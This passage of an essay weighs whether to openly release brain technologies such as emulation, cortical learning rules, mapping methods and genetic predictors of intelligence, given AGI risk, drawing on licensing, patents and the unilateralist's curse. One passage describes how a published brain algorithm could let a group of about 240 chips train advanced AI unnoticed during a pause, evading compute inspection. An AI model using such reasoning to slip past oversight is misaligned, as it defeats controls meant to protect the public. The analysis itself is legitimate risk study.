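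Benson-Tilsen uses the same kind of model to argue that slow technologies are worth pursuing. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, which gives it a 50% chance of arriving in just under 14 years. Suppose also that amplified people would eventually make the world safe from AGI, and that extra effort would let them do so in year 40 instead of year 50. The effort helps if AGI would have arrived between those years, which has a probability of 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probability that the effort helps is still about 1%.

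He is right that a low chance of being in time doesn't make a project worthless. But the result depends on AGI having the same chance of arriving in year 45 as next year, and on amplified people making the world safe. If they sped up AI instead, the damage from working on amplification would come in the same distant years. A developer who dismisses the harm because AGI is coming soon should discount the benefit for the same reason.

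### If current methods run out of ideas

Both forecasts could be too early. Benson-Tilsen doubts that AGI is close. He thinks today's models got most of their abilities by absorbing what people had already worked out, and that they remain much worse than people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. He also expects AI to do little to speed up the most important research, because coding was never what limited it.

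*TasteVal* weakens the second reason, since it left the coding to another agent and the best model still outperformed the experts. Its bearing on the first is less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. But the human experts did not invent anything either, so this may not support Benson-Tilsen. Of their submissions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little for anyone to invent much.

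Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested this in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political economy may be a poor guide to AI research, and Hall and Myers also note how quickly AI has been solving extremely hard open problems in mathematics. That is hard to explain if AI can only recombine what people have told it. AI progress could still stall for lack of ideas, but this seems less likely than it did a year ago.

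If it did happen, AI developers would have an obvious reason to look at the brain, and AI agents could help them use what they found. In *TasteVal*, when an agent's submission was at least half as efficient as the experts', it usually combined methods that other people had published. An AI agent that reads the literature and tries out combinations could test a newly published learning rule within days, and a company could have it in a model within months. A laboratory that publishes such a rule would supply the kind of component that the agents never came up with themselves.

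One argument that the brain has little left to offer AI is economic. AI research and development costs about $100–200 billion a year, and the relevant kinds of neuroscience perhaps $2–4 billion. If neuroscience contributed much more to AI than its share of the money, AI companies would be passing up a good investment by not funding it. This argument comes from the person who made the one-day estimate. That estimate allows for a small average contribution from neuroscience, but its author thinks the single most likely contribution is zero.

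The argument from low spending is less persuasive for published research, because a company can read it without paying for it. AI companies would spend little on neuroscience if it were useless to them, but also if they were content to let universities and charities pay for it. Their low spending does suggest that no AI company knows of a particular discovery it could buy.

### If governments pause AI

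A pause on AI would give slow technologies time to catch up, but only if it were long. Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks makes no difference to a technology that works through embryos. But if an international agreement moved the date of even odds to 2060, the chance in the last row of the table would rise to about a half, and an amplified generation would be a serious prospect.

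Benson-Tilsen argues that stopping AI research for twenty years would be of limited use if nobody spent the time on a lasting solution. He regrets not having started on amplification ten years ago.

For emulation, the author of the one-day estimate found that even a pause adds little. Suppose that the world pauses once AI is advanced enough to help build an emulation in *T* = 12 months, and that the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. Spending $100 million on emulation today might save *D* = 0.3 months of that work. The saving matters only if the pause would have collapsed in that short interval, just before the emulation was ready. The probability of that is about *hD*e^(−*hT*), which is highest when *h* = 1/*T*:

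*D*/(e*T*) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The author then gives only a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that countries could sustain such a pause. These inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out a pause that begins sooner and lasts for decades. In that case nobody would have advanced AI to do the work in a year, and a better mapping method published today could save far more than a week or two.

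A long pause would also make some publications much more dangerous, because AI built on the brain's methods might not need the large data centres that inspectors can find. In 2020, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate was that about 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match what a human brain does, and one high-end AI chip can do roughly that. One chip would then need twenty years to go through twenty years of human experience, but 240 chips could do it in a month if the work could be divided perfectly. The world has tens of millions of such chips, so a group of 240 would probably go unnoticed.

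That calculation assumes that somebody has found the brain's learning algorithm and made it run efficiently on chips, which nobody is known to have done. Much of the learning might have to happen in sequence, and a newborn brain already has structure that took evolution a very long time to produce. But even if the requirement were a hundred times larger, it would still be far less computing than a frontier AI company has. Benson-Tilsen doubts that governments could ban the search for new ideas. A published brain algorithm would give that search a large head start while everybody who obeyed the pause made no progress.

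A full emulation would be much easier to police, because it would need so many chips that the limits on large training runs would probably also stop it.

### When a release would change the date

An open release can bring AGI forward only if AI developers can use it before they reach AGI some other way. It also has to give them something sooner than they or another laboratory would have found it. Fast AI progress makes a published idea easier to exploit, but it also shortens the time before an AI system finds the same idea or a good substitute. A learning rule that would have saved AI developers three years if released in 2020 might save them three months now.

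A learning rule from the cortex that improved training on ordinary chips could meet these conditions today, even on Patel's dates. A cheaper way to map brains would take longer to have an effect, because someone would have to make the maps and then learn from them. It could matter if AGI arrives in the later 2030s or after a pause, but only if Byrnes is wrong that maps reveal little about how brains learn. Publishing a way to grow living neurons could affect AI's timing only once the neurons did some useful computation better than chips. A genetic predictor of intelligence could affect it only if AGI were at least two decades away, or about three for a strong method.

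## What open release does to control over a technology

A developer who has doubts about an open release can delay it, but cannot reverse it afterwards, because people who downloaded the code or the protocol can keep their copies and pass them on. Laboratories that the developer would have turned away get the same files as everyone else. If somebody discovers a danger two years later, the developer can publish a warning and keep its next version private, but the old version will still work.

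The developer can attach conditions to a release, but has to enforce them itself, one country at a time. Patents are probably the strongest tool for this, but a patent expires twenty years after the application, applies only in the country that granted it, and has no effect unless its owner is willing to sue (Scheinerman and Sherkow 2021, *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*). No treaty fills the gap. Even for genome editing, *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* finds no comprehensive global treaty, only national rules, summit statements and expert reports. Governments also struggle to enforce controls. In the comments under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes recalls that the United States once tried to put export controls on an algorithm, but they had no effect and the courts struck them down as unconstitutional.

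*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) cites Collingridge's dilemma: early on, people can steer a technology but don't know enough to steer it well, and by the time they know enough, they have lost most of their control. A developer who releases openly gives up that control at once, while still knowing little about what others will do. Waiting lets the developer decide later whether to release, which helps most if they expect to learn something important soon, but it also makes patients and other scientists wait.

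### When several groups hold the same secret

Often a developer isn't the only one who could publish. When several groups hold the same secret and any of them can release it, the most optimistic group decides for the rest, and that group is also the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises even if all the groups are unbiased and want what is best for everyone.

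Suppose that several laboratories have worked out the same learning rule from the cortex, and that publishing it would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. None of them knows this. Each makes its own estimate, which is the true value plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory publishes if its estimate is above zero, so it publishes by mistake if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. With *N* laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is

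1 − 0.841^*N*

This comes to 16% for one laboratory, 50% for four and 82% for ten. The figure rises because each additional laboratory is another chance for somebody to be badly wrong, even if no laboratory becomes more reckless.

The laboratories can reduce the risk without talking to one another if each demands a higher estimate before it publishes. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two laboratories and 1 for four, when the true values of such projects average zero and vary about as much as the errors in the estimates. If the four laboratories in the example used a threshold of 1, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 50% to about 9%. Little would be lost, because a discovery with a true value of +1 would still be published about 94% of the time.

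Voting, where possible, works even better. If five laboratories act separately, the chance of a harmful release is 58%, but if release requires a majority vote, the chance falls to 3%. In a precedent from biology, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar, in California, the following February.

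It is less obvious who should vote on a brain technology. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to undertake a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. Leaving them out biases the vote towards enthusiasts. Someone who shares Benson-Tilsen's view of emulation research is unlikely to be running an emulation laboratory, so a vote among such laboratories would miss most of the people who object. Consulting outsiders is also a problem, because they may have to learn the secret before they can judge it.

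The figures also depend on the laboratories making errors independently. If they have all read the same papers and share the same assumptions, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Each additional laboratory then adds less risk, but a vote among them also gives less protection.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that a rule of conformity would hold back progress. It cites people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and notes that dissenters already risk losing funding, promotion and sometimes their freedom. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. But Bostrom's group suspects that people remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and argues that scientists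 today, who win prizes for being original and first, may have lost most of the old reluctance to act alone.

The objection includes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, on the grounds that the possible harms are already widely understood and well-meaning individuals are only a minor factor. Brain algorithms don't fit that exception well, because the possible harm is disputed and indirect, and the person most likely to publish is a well-meaning scientist. So the curse probably matters more here than in most of science, though it justifies a higher bar for publishing rather than a ban.

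The reverse can also happen. If a treatment needs patents from several owners, any one of them can block it, so the most pessimistic owner decides whether it goes ahead.

### How long a secret lasts

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell nobody, but he correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later believed he had overestimated the German threat.

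The hydrogen bomb is the best example of a secret that lasted. Only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all of them kept quiet until the late 1970s, when the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it. The secret held for decades, but it had the powers of states protecting it, and outsiders still worked it out.

A biotechnology company or university has weak means of keeping a method secret, because its staff change jobs and take what they know with them. Suppose a project employs 200 people for ten years, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of passing on the central idea. The chance that nobody does is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. Independent rediscovery can end the secret even sooner. If five other laboratories each have a 20% chance per year of finding the same method, the chance that none does within two years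 is 0.8^10, or about 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show how small each risk has to be for a secret to last.

Even if a method is kept secret, rivals who learn that it works can invest in the problem with more confidence that it can be solved. Benson-Tilsen calls this stimulus diffusion and expects both it and the movement of staff to spread brain emulation methods. This is a particular problem for developers who want credit or investment for a method they are withholding, because they have to announce that they have it. E11 Bio gave rivals ten months' notice of PRISM in this way.

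Some supporters of emulation hope to avoid all this with a single, well-funded project that shares nothing until it has emulated a whole human brain. AI developers would never see the partial emulations made along the way. Benson-Tilsen thinks such a project is implausible. A human emulation would be by far the most complex thing people have ever built, and the work would take many years. The project would have to build small test emulations and partial models of neurons to check its methods, so it would hold dangerous results for much of that time, and one leak could be enough to defeat the plan.

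Isolation would also slow the project down. Benson-Tilsen makes this point about AI alignment, which he thinks a small group cut off from everyone else probably couldn't solve. Emulation needs microscopy, chemistry, cell biology and large-scale computing, and a secret project would have to do without most outside experts in those fields.

He allows an exception if a company has already found the brain's core algorithms but has not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. A secret emulation project would then have little left to leak, and it might be worth trying to finish first. The project could also be shorter, which would make it easier to contain. But the situation would be desperate, and nobody could count on recognising it in time.

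Secrecy can still delay the use of a method, and it is a poor plan only if the method must never get out. A developer who keeps a method private for two years delays its use by up to two years, which matters a good deal if Benson-Tilsen is right about AI.

### The case for openness

Openness lets outsiders find mistakes. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* explains that researchers value open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, because these models let them repeat earlier studies and build on them. Openness has the same benefit in brain and gene technologies. Because Eon Systems explained how it built its virtual fly, critics could work out how little of the fly's behaviour came from its brain. Herasight has been secretive about its intelligence score, so outsiders cannot check it as thoroughly. Scrutiny also matters for safety, since developers who are excited about a technology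 are less likely to notice what is wrong with it.

Openness also helps people who cannot afford a licence. A small hospital or a university in a poor country can use a published method to study a brain disease that no company would profit from treating.

The argument about power is the most important one for emulation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes a limit on power that emulation could remove. Today a billionaire who leads badly will probably build an unsuccessful organisation, because he or she has to work through other people. An emulation could spend its money on copies of itself, all with the same goal. With a thousand times the resources, it might get a thousand times as much done. A company or government with the only working emulation could therefore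 gain an enormous advantage. If many groups had the technology, they might at least keep one another in check.

A technology can still be used while it is kept secret. A laboratory that sells its learning rule to one AI company has sped up AI where alignment researchers, regulators and the public can't see it. If the rule will leak or somebody else will find it anyway, open publication at least gives everyone the same warning. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* adds that people who want a restricted AI model often build an open version of it, so restricting access may leave less-regulated copies in circulation that the original developer can't influence.

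These are good arguments, and for most biotechnologies they should win. They are weaker when a technology is dangerous no matter who holds it, because spreading power widely protects people from a tyrant but not from an accident that any holder could cause. If nobody knows how to align AGI, a hundred groups able to build it are no safer than one, and probably less safe, because any one of them could go ahead and build it.

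### General access to enhancement

Fairness matters most when the technology makes people more intelligent. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons for general access. The moral reason is that people who could benefit have a strong claim to do so. The reason he calls politico-ethical is that giving an enhancement only to people one approves of would cause a great deal of conflict, and others would be right to object, even if the choice could somehow be justified morally. He thinks this second reason would often make it impractical to select the recipients.

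He doesn't treat access as an absolute duty or think that whoever invents an effective method has to share it immediately. He assumes general access partly because it is a harder test. Amplification is easier to defend if only responsible people receive it, so an argument that it lowers the risk from AI is more convincing if it holds even when everyone can have it.

Safety is also a reason to share. Part 2 suggests that if some governments pursued intelligence amplification and refused to share it, others might rush to build AGI to avoid falling behind. A country that expected to get the same technology would have less reason to rush.

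Open access to a treatment doesn't require open release, but in practice it can be hard to provide one without the other. A company can keep a genetic predictor on its own computers, but a method for editing hundreds of genes would need skilled staff in every clinic that offered it, and soon thousands of people would know how to do it. General access to such a method would probably lead to something close to open release, whatever the inventor intended.

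### Open emulation and computer security

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that opening emulation technology would make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They think some arguments favour the more hopeful possibility, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source code.

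The effect of releasing the code depends on how easily someone could steal the computing power to run it. If computers are secure, anyone who wants to run a human emulation has to buy or rent thousands of top-end chips, and others are likely to notice. The emulation advocates at Carboncopies rely on this when they argue that a malicious person's hardware purchases and power use would stand out. With secure computers, free code lets many groups compete, and no single owner controls the technology. But if computing power is easy to steal, a skilled thief with the free code can run copies on other people's machines. The thief might also steal the file that contains somebody's scanned brain and run that person without their consent.

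Insecure computers would also make secrecy less effective. A thief who can take over thousands of well-guarded chips can probably steal unreleased code too. Keeping the code closed would delay such a thief and reduce the number of people who had the code, but it would not make emulations as safe as they would be if computers were secure. Very insecure computers are therefore at least as strong a reason not to build emulations yet as to build them in private.

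It is still unclear which of these situations we are in. AI has become very good at finding software flaws. Trump and colleagues report that Anthropic gave a restricted model to about fifty partners so that they could fix their systems, and that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The same paper warns that people may not be able to check and repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, an interview with the security specialist Joshua Saxe, discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, and how states could turn open-weight models into cyber weapons. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether it helps attackers or defenders more. A developer deciding today therefore can't assume that the condition for safe openness holds.

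Even perfect security would not stop open emulation code from speeding up AI, because an AI company could read the code for ideas and try them on its own chips without stealing anything. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition concerns who can run emulations and what they might do with them. It is therefore a good guide for someone close to a complete human emulation, but not much help to someone deciding whether to publish a very accurate model of a neuron.

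They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations from the start. If Benson-Tilsen is right, another advantage of this order is that AI developers would have fewer understood mechanisms to borrow. But Byrnes doubts that anyone could run a useful emulation without understanding it first, in which case this order isn't possible.

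### Delay and partial release

A developer who wants neither full openness nor full secrecy can delay publication. Writing about AI models used in biology, Trump and colleagues describe an "embargo window", the time after a developer has learned enough to worry and before the technology spreads. They think a delay is worthwhile only if people use it to reduce the danger, as Anthropic's partners did when they fixed their software. They want the developer to say in advance what would end the delay, such as a finished audit or an improved screening system. Otherwise the delay can become a way of keeping competitors out.

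A learning rule from the brain has no flaw to fix during the delay. Alignment researchers could study the rule early, but six months is a short time in a field that has progressed slowly for decades. The delay does more good by making AI developers wait too. If they would have found the same rule or a substitute within three months, publishing after six months doesn't speed them up. Delay is therefore more attractive when AI is moving fast, at least for a scientist who wants to publish eventually and can accept someone else getting credit for the discovery. It is hard to know when the danger has passed, though, because AI companies don't usually announce which ideas they have already had.

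Partial release means publishing most of a technology and leaving out the dangerous part. A recent example is Evo 2, an open AI model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life. Its developers excluded viruses that can infect human cells from the training data. Trump and colleagues report that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that leaving some viral data out of Evo 2 and two similar models reduced their performance on tasks related to misuse but preserved their overall function.

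A developer can remove a particular ability from a model and still release something useful. It is less certain how long the protection lasts, because the developer of an open model can't control what other people later add to it. Trump and colleagues therefore want evaluators to consider what a model might be able to do with more data, as well as what it can do when tested. Removing an ability can also hurt legitimate research, since scientists who study human viruses get a worse tool.

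Evo 2's developers also knew which data was dangerous and could separate it from the rest, an advantage that a brain-mapping laboratory would not have. If Byrnes is right about how the brain is organised, a laboratory could do something similar by publishing its maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem and withholding those of the cortex. The benefit would be limited, because so much about the mouse cortex is already public. A laboratory with a new mapping method couldn't do this, because the method has no dangerous part to remove.

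### Managed access

With managed access, a developer can record what users do, change the rules and cut someone off, none of which is possible after an open release. One example of managed access is Rosalind Biodefense, a programme through which OpenAI gives approved developers and government partners access to its AI for work on biodefence and public health.

Somebody has to decide whom to trust with the technology. Trump and colleagues worry that a developer will choose large, well-connected institutions it already has contracts with, and overlook the public health laboratories and researchers in poorer regions who might use the technology best. They want trust to depend on a person's role, competence and accountability, and they want outsiders to see how access was granted. A small developer may find such a system too expensive to run, and a commercial one will be tempted to approve anyone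 who pays.

Managed access controls a tool much better than it controls an idea. A customer who rents time on living neurons loses access to them when the rental ends, but one who learns from an emulation how the cortex forms a memory can use that knowledge elsewhere without breaching any security. The developer could limit what users see, for example by answering questions about a brain map without sharing the map. But the questions that most interest neuroscientists are often the ones whose answers would help an AI developer, so a limit tight enough to be safe would make the service much less useful.

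### Licences with forbidden uses

A patent owner can publish a method and still forbid particular uses of it. The best-known example is CRISPR, a cheap and flexible tool for editing genes. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds some of the basic patents. According to its *Licensing gene editing systems*, universities and other non-profits can use the technology for research without a written licence, and companies have taken more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014. The Broad does not license it to anyone for human germline editing, which makes changes that children inherit.

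It has other rules for farming, which Rozen sets out in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. Companies may not make gene drives, which spread a gene quickly through a whole wild species and could disrupt ecosystems, or sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new ones every year. They also may not modify tobacco, except for research that isn't meant to produce commercial tobacco or to make other products in the plant. Monsanto accepted these terms in 2016. Suppliers can pass similar terms on to their own customers. Under Sigma-Aldrich's *CRISPR Use License Agreement*, a buyer who breaks the rules immediately loses the right to use the product.

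Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017), in *The rise of the ethical license*, see several advantages in using patent licences to restrict how a technology is used. A patent owner can act quickly and alone, while lawmakers must first agree. The owner often invented the technology, and so may be the first to foresee a controversial use. Courts will enforce a licence, but not most professional guidelines, and the owner can make its restrictions narrower than a law's. The restrictions last long enough for a public debate, but end when the patent expires.

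Licences that forbid certain uses also have considerable weaknesses. Guerrini and colleagues point out that such a licence is worth less to the buyer, so the owner has to accept a lower price, and that the owner must also take responsibility for difficult moral judgements. Scheinerman and Sherkow object that the public has no direct say in these judgements and that a private owner could quickly reverse them. *Patents over ‘technologies’* notes that people who can't get a licence may develop a way around the patent. The terms also bind only those who need a licence and care about the consequences of not having one. The Broad's licence to the company Editas already prohibited editing human embryos when He Jiankui did so in China.

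A clause against using a brain technology to develop AI would be even harder to enforce. Somebody may notice gene drives and tobacco plants because they are physical, but an AI company could hide a borrowed learning rule in a training run. The patent might not apply anyway. If it covers a way of mapping brains, a company that only reads the published map hasn't used the method. If it covers the learning rule, the application has to explain the rule well enough for other experts to use it, so people in countries without the patent can use it freely.

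A forbidden-use clause could still deter a large company with a reputation to protect and a legal department, and it is easy to include in a licence that the developer was going to sell anyway. Patents can also make users more open. Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at MIT, planned to enforce gene drive patents against academics who didn't disclose their research plans and the safety issues those plans raised. A brain-mapping laboratory could similarly require licensees to say what they were using the method for, which would at least give others some warning.

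### A test for what to publish

These options all assume that the developer already thinks a release might be dangerous. Byrnes offers a way to judge that. He has complained for years that researchers publish discoveries because people will need them to align AGI, without asking whether people will also need them to build it. If a discovery is needed to build AGI, he argues, somebody is bound to publish it before AGI arrives, so alignment researchers will get it anyway, and publishing it now mainly helps people build AGI sooner.

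The discoveries worth publishing are those that help alignment but aren't needed to build AGI. Byrnes gives an example from reinforcement learning, where he separates the question of what an AI should want from how to build an AI that gets what it wants. Developers can build a very capable system without a good answer to the first question, so publishing such an answer does little to speed up AI.

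A learning rule from the cortex fails this test. AI developers might reach AGI without it, but it could help them a great deal, and Byrnes wants to publish work that is of almost no help in building AGI. A map of the circuits behind compassion passes, but a cheap mapping method passes only if Byrnes is right that brain maps reveal little about learning. The test is less useful for judging a genetic predictor of intelligence. AI developers would learn nothing from the predictor, but it may change how many gifted people work for them.

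One objection is that alignment researchers may need a discovery early, even if it would come out eventually. Byrnes himself stresses that some of their work has to happen in sequence and can't be hurried. If publishing a discovery five years early brings AGI forward by one year, alignment researchers get four more years to work with it but one year less in total. Whether that helps depends on how much they can do without the discovery. If publishing it brings AGI forward by the full five years, they get no extra time with the discovery.

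The harder problem is that the test relies on the judgement of the person who wants to publish. Byrnes believes that many researchers who work on new and more powerful kinds of AI sincerely think they are making AI safer, and describe their work in words such as "robustness" and "interpretability". He compares them to environmentalists who harm the environment by opposing nuclear power. Such researchers would apply his test honestly and pass their own work. A developer who wants a more reliable answer could show the discovery to a few people who are likely to disagree and let them decide, though they would then know the secret too.

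## What a developer loses by giving a biotechnology away

A developer loses something by publishing even a discovery that passes Byrnes's test. A laboratory may spend years and many millions of dollars developing a method that anyone who reads the paper can then use for little more than the price of the materials. Economists call this the appropriability problem, because whoever pays to produce knowledge can collect, or appropriate, only part of its value to others.

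Richard Nelson wrote about the problem in basic science in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow wrote about it for invention in general in 1962. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* points out that an inventor who sells information to one customer creates a competitor, since the customer can copy it for almost nothing. The inventor can keep the information for private use instead, but may not be the person best able to exploit it. For example, a neuroscience laboratory that finds a learning rule in the cortex probably has no large AI model to try it on.

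Finding a buyer is hard too. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. Arrow suggested that they might rely on what such information had been worth on average in the past. An AI company that did this would offer little for a learning rule, because few of the major advances in deep learning seem to have needed neuroscience.

Arrow argues that basic research suffers most because its main use is in further research. Suppose one inventor discovers that a certain metal resists heat, and this prompts another to test similar metals. The second inventor has used the first one's discovery, but the first could not collect a fee for that under any workable patent law. Similarly, an AI developer who reads about a brain map and gets an idea for a better memory system owes the mapmakers nothing.

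Much of what the developer loses goes to the technology's users. The following example applies Arrow's model to invented numbers. Suppose mapping a block of brain tissue costs $100,000, and laboratories map 20 blocks a year at that price and would map one more for every $1,000 the price fell. A developer then finds a way to map a block for $20,000. With a patent, the developer's most profitable royalty is $50,000 a block, which makes the price $70,000. Laboratories map 50 blocks a year, and the developer collects $2.5 million. If the developer gives the method away, competition brings the price down to $20,000 and laboratories map 100 blocks a year. The developer loses the $2.5 million a year, but the laboratories are $3.75 million a year better off than under the patent. They save $2.5 million on the first 50 blocks, and the other 50 are worth $1.25 million more to them than they cost.

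So society does better with the free method once it exists, but a developer who expects to earn nothing may never look for it.

### What exclusivity pays for

A developer with exclusive rights can sell a treatment or service for more than it costs to provide, or charge other companies to license it. After an open release, competition lowers prices and leaves little to repay the research. The developer also has less to offer investors, who expect a share of later profits. Another company might still buy the developer for its staff and unpublished work, but it would pay less because its rivals could already use the released technology. A developer with no patents also has none to trade for permission to use somebody else's.

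If the technology is a treatment, the hardest thing to replace may be the money for clinical trials. The founder of a company that hopes to edit genes in adult brains guessed it would take $20–40 million to reach the market. That may well be too low. A scientist who works on gene-modified immune cells thought it could take 10 to 20 years, and perhaps $5–10 million, just to prove the idea in mice.

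The best commercial argument against opening a therapy is that it may leave nobody willing to pay for a trial. A trial shows whether the treatment works and is safe, and competitors with the same treatment can use the results without having paid for them, so a developer may not expect to recover the cost. Without a trial, an open treatment could reach fewer patients than a patented one, which gives patients as much reason as investors to care about this argument.

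The argument is weaker for a tool that other companies use to develop therapies. A company can still patent a treatment it builds with a free gene editor. American law also gives a new biological medicine twelve years on the market before regulators can approve a copy that relies on its trials.

### Patents, trade secrets and open release

A developer who wants to keep some of this income can patent the technology, which restricts its use but makes the method public, or keep the method secret, which does not otherwise restrict its use.

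| | Who can read the method | Who may use it | How long control lasts | What an AI developer who wants only the idea gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Everyone, usually 18 months after the application | Licensees, and anyone in a country without the patent | About 20 years | The idea, after a short wait |
| Trade secret | Staff and trusted partners | Anyone who finds it independently | Until it leaks or somebody else finds it | Nothing, until then |
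| Open release | Everyone, at once | Everyone, within any licence terms | No lasting control over the idea | The idea, often with working code and data |

For a developer worried about AI, a patent is therefore much closer to an open release than to a secret. It may earn money from hospitals and drug companies, which need the method itself and must respect the law, but it probably won't earn much from an AI company that takes only the underlying principle.

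In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) writes that natural phenomena can in practice be patented, because the line between natural and man-made things is blurry. In 1959 he had assumed that they could not be. He describes a patent on an antibody that recognises a particular molecule on the surface of stem cells. The patent also claimed "other antibodies" that recognise the same molecule, which in effect gave its owner rights to the molecule itself. A laboratory could try to write an equally broad claim to something it found in the brain.

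Nelson thinks that patenting a method other researchers need would be bad for science. The usual defence of patents applies to finished products, whose buyers pay somewhat more so that inventors have a reason to invent. The owner of a patent on a research method can decide who takes part in the field, and some owners have used this power to keep competitors out. Nelson expects this to slow progress, which usually comes from many groups trying different ideas. Someone who wants to slow brain research because it could speed up dangerous AI would probably gain little from the patent, since it would mostly slow down the medical researchers who need the method itself, while AI companies that only want the principle could carry on.

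Secrecy is the only one of the three that keeps the idea from AI developers, and how well it works depends on what the developer sells. A company that maps brains in its own laboratory can deliver the maps without revealing its method, but one that sells a gene editor can't hide the editor's structure for long, because a customer can analyse the protein. Arrow adds that any productive use of information reveals some of it. A rival who makes the same discovery independently may even patent it.

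### How much money is at stake

The gene-splicing patents of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer are the standard example of what a basic biological method can earn. Stanford University nearly missed the deadline to apply for them. Cohen and Boyer published their work on recombinant DNA in 1973, and Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's technology transfer office, learned of it from a newspaper article the following year. American law gives inventors one year after publication to apply for a patent. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*, Reimers had a week left to apply by the time everyone involved had agreed on a plan.

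European law generally doesn't give inventors a year to apply for a patent after publishing, so a laboratory that posts a preprint first usually loses its European patent rights immediately. An undecided developer can apply, then publish, and decide later whether to charge for using the technology.

Stanford made $255 million from licensing the patents, according to IPWatchdog's *Universities* (2018). The first patent came in 1980 and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the income averaged about $15 million a year. Because the money was still years away in 1974, an investor then who wanted a return of 10% a year would have valued it at about $68 million, assuming equal annual payments. Very few university patents earn anything like this, so most developers would give up far less by releasing a method.

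People still argue about whether the patents helped the method to spread. Critics quoted by IPWatchdog say that such a useful technique was unlikely to go unused, and that licences only made products more expensive to develop. IPWatchdog doubts the critics, and notes that many people credit the technique with starting the American biotechnology industry. But the industry grew up with the patents in place, so we can't tell from its success how it would have done without them.

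Brain mapping involves larger sums, although very little of the money would have gone to the developer of a better method. Asimov Press cites Wellcome's estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, on top of the $7–21 billion for proofreading. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, which works out to $70,000–210,000 per person-year.

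The cost of reconstructing a neuron has been falling for a long time. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* estimates that it was $16,500 for the original roundworm map and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, the bottom of Wellcome's range for proofreading. The $100 million project that now looks possible would lower the cost to about $1.40 per neuron.

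A laboratory that publishes such a method gives up only what it could have charged willing buyers, and nobody was about to spend $7 billion on a map of a mouse brain. The commercial value depends on how many maps people would order at the new price. Payne cites estimates that later maps might cost tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps as little as $10 million. If research funders ordered ten at $10 million and the developer took a 10% royalty, it would earn $10 million in total. That would be significant income for a small non-profit, but it is a tiny fraction of the savings.

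Giving the results away costs money as well. Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so E11 Bio expects it will have to compress the data as it arrives. Somebody also has to write the instructions and answer questions from laboratories that can't get the method to work.

### Giving away one thing and selling another

A company can recover some of the lost income if the free technology increases demand for something it sells. Cortical Labs publishes code for its living neurons and charges for the machines that house them. Two companies that use AI to design or analyse molecules have taken this approach further.

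One is Profluent, which in 2024 released OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor designed with AI. Profluent's *Gene Editing* sets out the terms. The editor's protein sequence is public, and companies can use it in commercial treatments without paying, but they must first sign a licence that limits them to ethical uses. Profluent asks permission to name them as users and wants to hear when a product reaches the clinic. It has applied for patent protection, so it can still take action against someone who ignores the terms.

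Mishcon de Reya's *Profluent's OpenCRISPR-1* points out that Profluent opened the OpenCRISPR-1 editor but not the AI that designed it. The company uses that technology to produce editors customised to a client's needs, which it charges for. The law firm adds that users of the free editor may also need other licences, because older CRISPR patents held by other institutions could still apply.

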